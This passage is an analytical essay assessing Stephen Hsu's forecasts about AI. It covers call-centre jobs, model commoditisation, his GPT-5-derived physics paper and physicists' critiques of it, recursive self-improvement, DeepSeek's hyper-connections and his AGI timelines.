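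Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI is helping the call centre industry to expand. Cheaper calls lead companies to serve more customers, much as more efficient steam engines increased the demand for coal. Hsu's forecast did not account for this. In 2023 he cited a study of about 5,000 support agents in which an AI assistant raised productivity by around 15 percent. He guessed that his company's tools could raise it by 30 percent, so that a call centre would need a third fewer people. A 30 percent gain would in fact reduce staff by 23 percent if the number of calls stayed the same, and with enough extra calls it would not reduce staff at all.

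But rising employment doesn't show that Slok is right, because we would also expect it if, as Hsu says, hardly anyone had deployed the technology. And there are some signs of strain. Ammachchi's *The Philippine Paradox* (2026) reports that revenue is still rising while job growth slows. The industry's trade association has shifted its strategy from adding staff to developing AI skills and higher-value work, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026). CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) describes automation starting to take over tasks in both countries.

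Hsu predicted "dramatic effects" on employment "in coming years", and in 2024 he raised the possibility that AI would replace half of these workers within five years, by 2029. Almost three years after his trip to Manila, the effect on employment is still fairly small, though the slower hiring suggests that it may be growing. He seems to have been more accurate about what the technology could do than about how fast companies would adopt it.

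### Have models become a commodity?

In February 2023 Hsu predicted that language models would become a commodity, and this was soon true for his own company. Later that year he told Grammens that SuperFocus could plug in GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 or Meta's Llama 2, and he doubted that it was wise to invest a billion dollars in a company that built such models.

In summer 2026 Hsu returned to the subject with evidence from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose a model for each request. He said that Chinese models accounted for most of its recent growth in tokens, while the number of tokens from American models was roughly flat. He considered one of the Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM 5.2, close to the best American models at programming and much cheaper to run. Developers could save money by sending it the easier tasks.

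He cautioned that American models might cost five or ten times as much per token, so Chinese companies would have to supply five or ten times as many tokens to earn the same revenue. OpenRouter's users are also not typical, since people who sign up for a service that makes switching easy are likely to care about price.

Hsu was right that many suppliers would compete on price and quality, and models are now close to interchangeable for routine work. But buyers of a true commodity don't pay five times more for one supplier's version, so the price gap also shows that his prediction falls short at the frontier, where customers still pay a large premium for a somewhat better model.

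Hsu argued that this competition could leave AI companies overvalued. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning to go public at valuations of about $1 trillion each. If cheaper models took much of the expected growth, he said, OpenAI might be worth $300 billion, and buyers would be paying more than three times what the company was worth. He offered the $300 billion figure as an illustration, not an estimate. In 2024 he had argued that there was a bubble because the models were doing little useful work. By 2026 he thought they had real economic value, above all in programming, but that investors could still lose money because competition would keep prices down.

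### His commercial interests

Many of these opinions favour Hsu's business. SuperFocus gains if customers believe that raw models are unreliable, that attached memory fixes them and that the valuable work lies in applications. It had raised millions of dollars in venture capital by 2023. One investor, a private equity fund in Manila, introduced it to call-centre companies. Jaan Tallinn, a billionaire who funds work on AI safety, has invested in some of Hsu's companies, and some of OpenAI's founders were early investors in Genomic Prediction. Hsu also advises venture capital and other investment firms. His statement in 2024 that almost nobody had deployed this technology at scale is more credible because he was selling it, although he added that he knew of no competitor as close to deployment as SuperFocus.

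The summer 2026 episode opens with a hiring notice for "some friends at Mechanize", a startup that builds environments for training and testing language models and whose customers include the top AI companies. Hsu read out salaries of $300,000 to $500,000 and told listeners they had a very good chance of an interview if they applied through his link. He did not say in the notice whether he was paid for it. Later in the episode he argued that specialised training data is one of the main bottlenecks in improving models, which is good for companies like Mechanize.

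## AI in physics research and self-improving models: Hsu's view in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Hsu was still disappointed with reasoning models as research assistants. By October he was writing a physics paper based on an idea from GPT-5. He revealed the idea's source only after *Physics Letters B* had accepted the paper, which he thought was the first research article in theoretical physics whose main idea came from an AI. In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, he introduced a companion paper on how he had worked with the models. He told the story at length on 18 December 2025 in episode 101 of the Manifold podcast, *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*.

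### The idea from GPT-5

The Schrödinger equation governs how a quantum state changes over time. It is linear, so adding two solutions gives another solution. Nobody knows whether linearity is exactly true of nature or just a very good approximation. In the 1980s Steven Weinberg explored nonlinear versions, in which the rule for changing the state depends on the state itself. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski showed that such a rule would allow faster-than-light signals. In 2014 Hsu and C. M. Ho argued that it would also instantly entangle objects light years apart.

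Hsu was using the 2014 paper to test how well models understood physics. GPT-5 summarised it correctly, then offered to redo the analysis in a little-used formulation of quantum field theory by Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger. Hsu told it to go ahead.

The Tomonaga-Schwinger method cuts spacetime into slices, each a snapshot of all of space, and moves the quantum state from one slice to the next. A slice can also move forward at one place before another. If x and y are too far apart for light to pass between them, then moving the slice forward at x and then at y should give the same result as doing it in the opposite order. Otherwise the physics would depend on an arbitrary choice of slices, which relativity forbids. GPT-5 worked out what this requires when a state-dependent term N joins the usual energy term H:

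[H(x), N_y] + [N_x, H(y)] + [N_x, N_y] + iħ(δ_y N_x − δ_x N_y) = 0

Here [A, B] means AB − BA, which is zero when the order of A and B makes no difference. The quantity δ_y N_x is the change in the extra term at x when the slice moves forward at y. It appears because N depends on the state, which changes when the slice moves.

*Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Hsu, 2025) applied this condition to three kinds of nonlinear term. Two of them, which depend on conditions at other places or in the past, failed. One of these was a model that David Kaplan and Rajendran had designed to respect relativity, which a referee had asked Hsu to test. The third kind, like one of Weinberg's, depends only on conditions at a single point. It passed, provided that measurements at distant points do not disturb each other. Hsu argued that nonlinear evolution would cause them to do so, and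 concluded that even local nonlinear terms conflict with relativity.

### Generators and verifiers

Hsu had one copy of a model, the generator, propose a step, and another copy or a different model, the verifier, look for mistakes. In a sample verifier prompt a few sentences long, he told the model that it was a world-class theoretical physicist and should check every equation and every step of reasoning. He passed results between GPT-5, Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen-Max until they agreed. On the Kaplan-Rajendran model, for instance, Gemini and Qwen-Max first got the answer wrong and reached GPT-5's answer after several cycles. Hsu then checked it himself.

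He also learned from cases where the models never agreed. One model suggested using theorems from axiomatic quantum field theory, which is not Hsu's area, and the verifiers kept switching between approving and rejecting the idea. After studying the field, he concluded the suggestion was wrong, because a nonlinear theory probably violates the axioms behind the theorems. He compared working with the models to having a "brilliant but unreliable genius colleague".

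There is good evidence for the method in mathematics. Hsu (2026), in *How useful is AI for research?*, cites a pipeline by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang that solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using models that typically solved only one alone. But several verifiers are much better than one only if they tend to miss different errors. If each of three verifiers misses a certain error 30 percent of the time, all three will miss it about 3 percent of the time when their failures are independent, but 30 percent of the time when they always fail together. Models trained on much the same text may well be closer to the second case.

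### What other physicists found

The verifiers do seem to have missed the same flaw. Oppenheim (2025) showed in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* that GPT-5's condition tests whether a theory is local, not whether it is linear. A linear theory fails if it links distant points directly, while Weinberg's local nonlinear term passes, even though Gisin and Polchinski's objection applies to it. Suppose that Alice and Bob share an entangled pair of particles. When Alice measures hers, the expected value of a measurement on Bob's particle changes at once. If the equation for Bob's particle depends on that expected value, Alice has changed the equation from far away. GPT-5's condition leaves out both entanglement and measurement. Oppenheim asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review Hsu's paper, and none found the flaw without a hint.

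Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, accepted the condition as a proper test of covariance but thought Hsu had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. He argued that if the nonlinear term is local, moving the slice at y has no effect on the expected value at x, so the troublesome terms vanish and the theory passes. The theory still allows faster-than-light signals once somebody makes a measurement, but Diósi regards that as a separate problem. He also pointed out that Hsu's evidence to the contrary came from the 2014 work, where the nonlinear term was nonlocal from the start. By November 2026, *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) had described the claim that nonlinear theories typically violate the condition as already rebutted by other physicists.

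Kajuri was kinder in *AI's First Physics Paper*, comparing the AI to a promising graduate student. Kajuri liked the central idea and thought the result on the Kaplan-Rajendran model might be useful. But GPT-5 had overlooked a 1994 paper by Torre and Varadarajan, which showed that the Tomonaga-Schwinger method generally breaks down for evolution between arbitrary slices when spacetime has more than two dimensions. Hsu replied that the obstacle they found concerns slices that are far apart, whereas his condition concerns tiny changes to a single slice. The distinction is fair, but it leaves open whether the full theory makes sense.

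Some of the criticism was about disclosure. The physics paper's acknowledgement mentions using AI "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work" but leaves out the origin of the main idea. A reader raised this in a comment on *Theoretical Physics Slop*, a blog post by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit. Oppenheim and Kajuri nevertheless praised Hsu for being open about the idea's origin in the companion paper.

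In summer 2026 Hsu still thought the paper was "all correct" and attributed much of the hostility to the use of AI. That may explain some of the abuse he received online, but it doesn't answer Oppenheim's and Diósi's mathematical objections. GPT-5's equation has held up better than the conclusion Hsu drew from it. GPT-5's first suggestion already contained the mistaken conclusion that a local rule depending nonlinearly on the state could not be independent of the slicing, and Hsu's 2014 work gave him a reason to believe it.

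The case does show that a model could suggest a research direction that an experienced physicist found worth a month's work. It is weaker evidence that the generator-verifier method catches conceptual errors. A later particle physics result with GPT-5.2, a new formula, had a more reliable check. OpenAI reports that the formula satisfies a standard relation for building complicated particle interactions from simpler ones.

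### From physics to self-improvement

Hsu also tested models on physics because he thinks their skill at it indicates how close they are to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI models design and test better versions of themselves. In the summer 2026 episode, he argued that designing a neural network is much like research in mathematics and physics, so models that get good at one will soon be good at the other. A model could then suggest changes to its own architecture, try them on small networks, and use the best ones in its successor, which would be better at finding the next improvement. Hsu thought there could be "really significant RSI activity in the next year or two", or by about summer 2028. An accelerating rate of improvement in models would be the sign of it.

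Hsu thought, but wasn't certain, that the recent gains in mathematics and physics came mostly from post-training on problems that professors, postdocs and other experts had worked through in detail. He called this approach "brute force-ish" but saw no sign that it was running out. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a training method that partly fits his account. The company first trains a separate model for each field on high-quality examples. But each model then also practises, with reinforcement learning rewarding its successful attempts, before a single model learns from all of them. Hsu described models that improve by reasoning and checking their own work as an ideal for the future, though this practice stage is already a version of it. If practice matters more than he thought, progress depends less on how many experts the companies can hire.

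He also argued that specialised data and architecture, rather than code, are the bottlenecks to better models. AI now writes perhaps 90 percent of the code at the leading companies, but the code for training a huge model may be only a few hundred lines long because it calls on existing libraries. He thought the best possible architecture might be ten or a hundred times as efficient as today's.

Hsu is right that automating programming is not enough for self-improvement, but he understates how much engineering goes into those libraries. DeepSeek had to write specialised software to overlap computation with communication, save memory and make its new architecture efficient enough to use. This work is part of architecture research, since a design that runs too slowly is useless. If models can write such software too, this correction makes his timeline more plausible.

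Computing power is a bigger omission. Hsu mentioned it only as a condition, although the cost of large trials had been central to his 2024 estimate. His answer in 2026 was to test ideas first on models with 8 or 10 billion connections. Such tests need relatively little computing power, since the amount required for training is roughly proportional to the number of connections in use times the number of tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion connections at a time and trained on 33 trillion tokens. An 8-billion-connection model trained on 160 billion tokens, the same ratio of tokens to connections as Chinchilla, would need about 1/1,300 as much computing. However, some faults appear only in larger models, as they did in the example Hsu chose.

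### DeepSeek's hyper-connections

Hsu's example was an improvement in DeepSeek-V4 called manifold-constrained hyper-connections. He described hyper-connections as side channels, through which one layer of a network can leave information for a layer further on without pushing it through the layers between. Ordinary networks can already do this. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a running signal, so information from an early layer can reach a late one unchanged. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, a paper from ByteDance, replaced the single running signal with several parallel ones that the network learns to mix:

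X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F(A_l X_l)

X_l contains the parallel signals, typically four, entering layer l. A_l combines them into one input for the layer F, and C_l adds the layer's output back to them. The small square matrix B_l mixes the signals with one another.

Zhu and colleagues reported significant improvements in language models, but DeepSeek ran into trouble when it scaled up the design. After many layers, the original signal has been multiplied by all the B matrices. If each one strengthens it by 10 percent, 84 of them strengthen it about 3,000-fold. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues measured amplification that peaked at about 3,000-fold in a model with 27 billion connections. The model's error also jumped unexpectedly at around training step 12,000.

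Hsu said DeepSeek fixed this by requiring the squared norm of every row and column (the sum of the squares of its entries) to equal one. The actual rule is that no entry may be negative and the entries of every row and column must add up to one. Hsu's version would not have worked. For example, a four-by-four matrix whose entries are all 0.5 meets his condition, since each row has a squared norm of 4 × 0.25 = 1, but it turns the signals (1, 1, 1, 1) into (2, 2, 2, 2), so ten such layers would amplify them 1,024-fold. Under DeepSeek's rule, the equal entries would be 0.25, and the signals would stay at (1, 1, 1, 1). In general, a matrix that satisfies DeepSeek's rule never increases the overall size of the signals, and neither does a product of such matrices.

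Hsu may have been thinking of orthogonal matrices, whose rows have a squared norm of one and are also perpendicular to each other. These matrices preserve the size of a signal exactly, and *oHC* (2026) later built hyper-connections from them.

DeepSeek enforces its rule by rescaling the columns and rows in turn, 20 times, which gets close to the target without reaching it exactly. The constraint greatly reduced instability, but Yang and Gao (2026) found in *mHC-lite* that some remained and that the small errors can build up through the layers. They proposed a simpler construction that satisfies the rule exactly.

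Hsu gets some details wrong, but the example supports his main point. DeepSeek found the cause and the remedy with linear algebra that a physicist or mathematician would recognise. Architecture research also has an advantage over theoretical physics, because a bad design eventually shows up in the measured error, while Hsu's paper had no comparable test. But the DeepSeek team also had to find a fault that appeared during large-scale training and write software that kept the extra training time to 6.7 percent. A model that is good at proofs might not be equally good at these tasks.

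The example is little evidence either way on whether architectures ten or a hundred times better exist. In DeepSeek's experiments, unconstrained hyper-connections lowered the error by only 0.027. Another change in V4 improved efficiency more, this one to the attention mechanism. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the computation per token and 10 percent of the working memory of its predecessor, V3.2. These savings are large, but they apply to running a model on long texts, and Hsu's claim also covered how efficiently models learn.

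### Recombination and new ideas

Hsu distinguishes between recombining known ideas and having a new one. A model recombines when it applies a technique from one field to a problem in another, as GPT-5 did with the Tomonaga-Schwinger method. This can look like genius to somebody who knows only one of the fields, but once experts from both have studied the result, they may recognise it as a straightforward combination. Hsu put the best-known mathematical result by an AI at the time, on Erdős's unit distance conjecture, in this category. A new idea would be one that nobody had published in any field, and his example was Einstein proposing special relativity.

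Hsu was sympathetic to the mathematician Terence Tao's suggestion that most human research is recombination too. He counted DeepSeek's work as an example, since its ingredients were already in the literature. So his argument about self-improvement doesn't require models to have new ideas. If there are 10 options for one part of a network, 20 for another and 30 for a third, there are 6,000 possible designs, which is more than human researchers can try. A model could pick the most promising ones and test them.

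In summer 2026 Hsu thought models were widely useful in frontier research but "maybe not quite at the level" of the very best human researchers. He expected them to become as useful to a professor as a very good graduate student or postdoc. He knew of departments that had discussed admitting fewer PhD students as a result, though none had done so.

Results in mathematics soon made this verdict outdated. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the field. On 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, according to GeekRadar (*OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, December 2026). The best human mathematicians had failed to settle either question,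 so AI is no longer behind them, at least in solving hard, well-defined problems.

Hsu could still say that the proofs recombine known ideas. But whether a proof does this becomes a less useful test as results get stronger, because experts can trace almost any proof back to earlier work once they understand it. Models could keep failing this test while solving problems that no human can.

### Teams of agents

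Hsu also thought that a large team of agents might have abilities that no single model has. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, and members of a team can have different roles, such as generating ideas, checking them or supervising others. He borrowed the phrase "more is different" from the physicist Philip Anderson, who pointed out that huge numbers of atoms behave in ways one would not predict from a single atom. He also compared such a team to the Manhattan Project, which needed theorists, engineers and experimental physicists to build something none of them could have built alone. He suggested that new abilities could appear in a "phase transition" once enough agents worked together in the right way.

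His evidence supports a more gradual change. He said performance on tests seems to rise steadily as developers add agents and time. Repeated attempts can explain much of that. If one attempt has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem, 300 independent attempts have about a 95 percent chance of producing at least one success, which a reliable verifier can pick out. This looks like a new ability, although each agent already had a small chance of succeeding. A real phase transition would require the team to solve problems that single agents have essentially no chance of solving, for example by dividing them into parts. Hsu admitted that nobody yet knew what large teams could do. He cited a talk by Noam Brown, an AI researcher at OpenAI, on how standard tests fail to measure this because large teams take so long to test.

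### Has he changed his 2024 estimate?

Hsu does not appear to have given a new date for AGI or superintelligence since 2024. In the December 2025 episode he said "I don't think we're really that close to AGI" and thought it was further away than people would have said a year or two earlier.

Hsu spent much of this period interviewing people for a documentary about AI in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its working title was *Dreamers and Doomers*, after those who want to build AI as fast as possible and those who fear it will kill everyone. He later changed it to *Machine God*, partly because people in the second group disliked being called doomers. He wants the film to make powerful people take recursive self-improvement and the gradual loss of human control seriously. The show notes for Manifold's *AI DOOM*, an interview with the safety researcher Jesse Hoogland, describe the film as being about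 the area "in the last days before AGI". This publicity line doesn't fit well with what Hsu had said in December.

On Manifold in 2026, Hsu also interviewed Jaan Tallinn, in an episode released on 21 May, and Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher. Talking to Ngo, Hsu guessed that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, saw the scaling of transformers as an interim phase before an AI that learns more as people do. Hsu added, "who knows when we'll get to that architecture".

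Hsu has not withdrawn his 2024 estimate that superintelligence is 20 to 30 years away. Significant self-improvement by 2028 is a different milestone, and he did not say how quickly it would lead to superintelligence. But he has changed his mind about self-improvement, which in 2024 he thought implausible in the near term. That change undermines the older estimate, which assumed that the search for new architectures would be slow. If models take over much of that search within two years, there is much less reason to expect it to take decades.

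Rapid progress in mathematics strongly influenced both Hsu and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, but Patel drew a bolder conclusion. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Hsu's forecast for self-improvement is close to Patel's timing. Hsu's only published date for superintelligence is later than Erdil's median, but he gave it as an outer bound and before most of the progress that changed Patel's mind.
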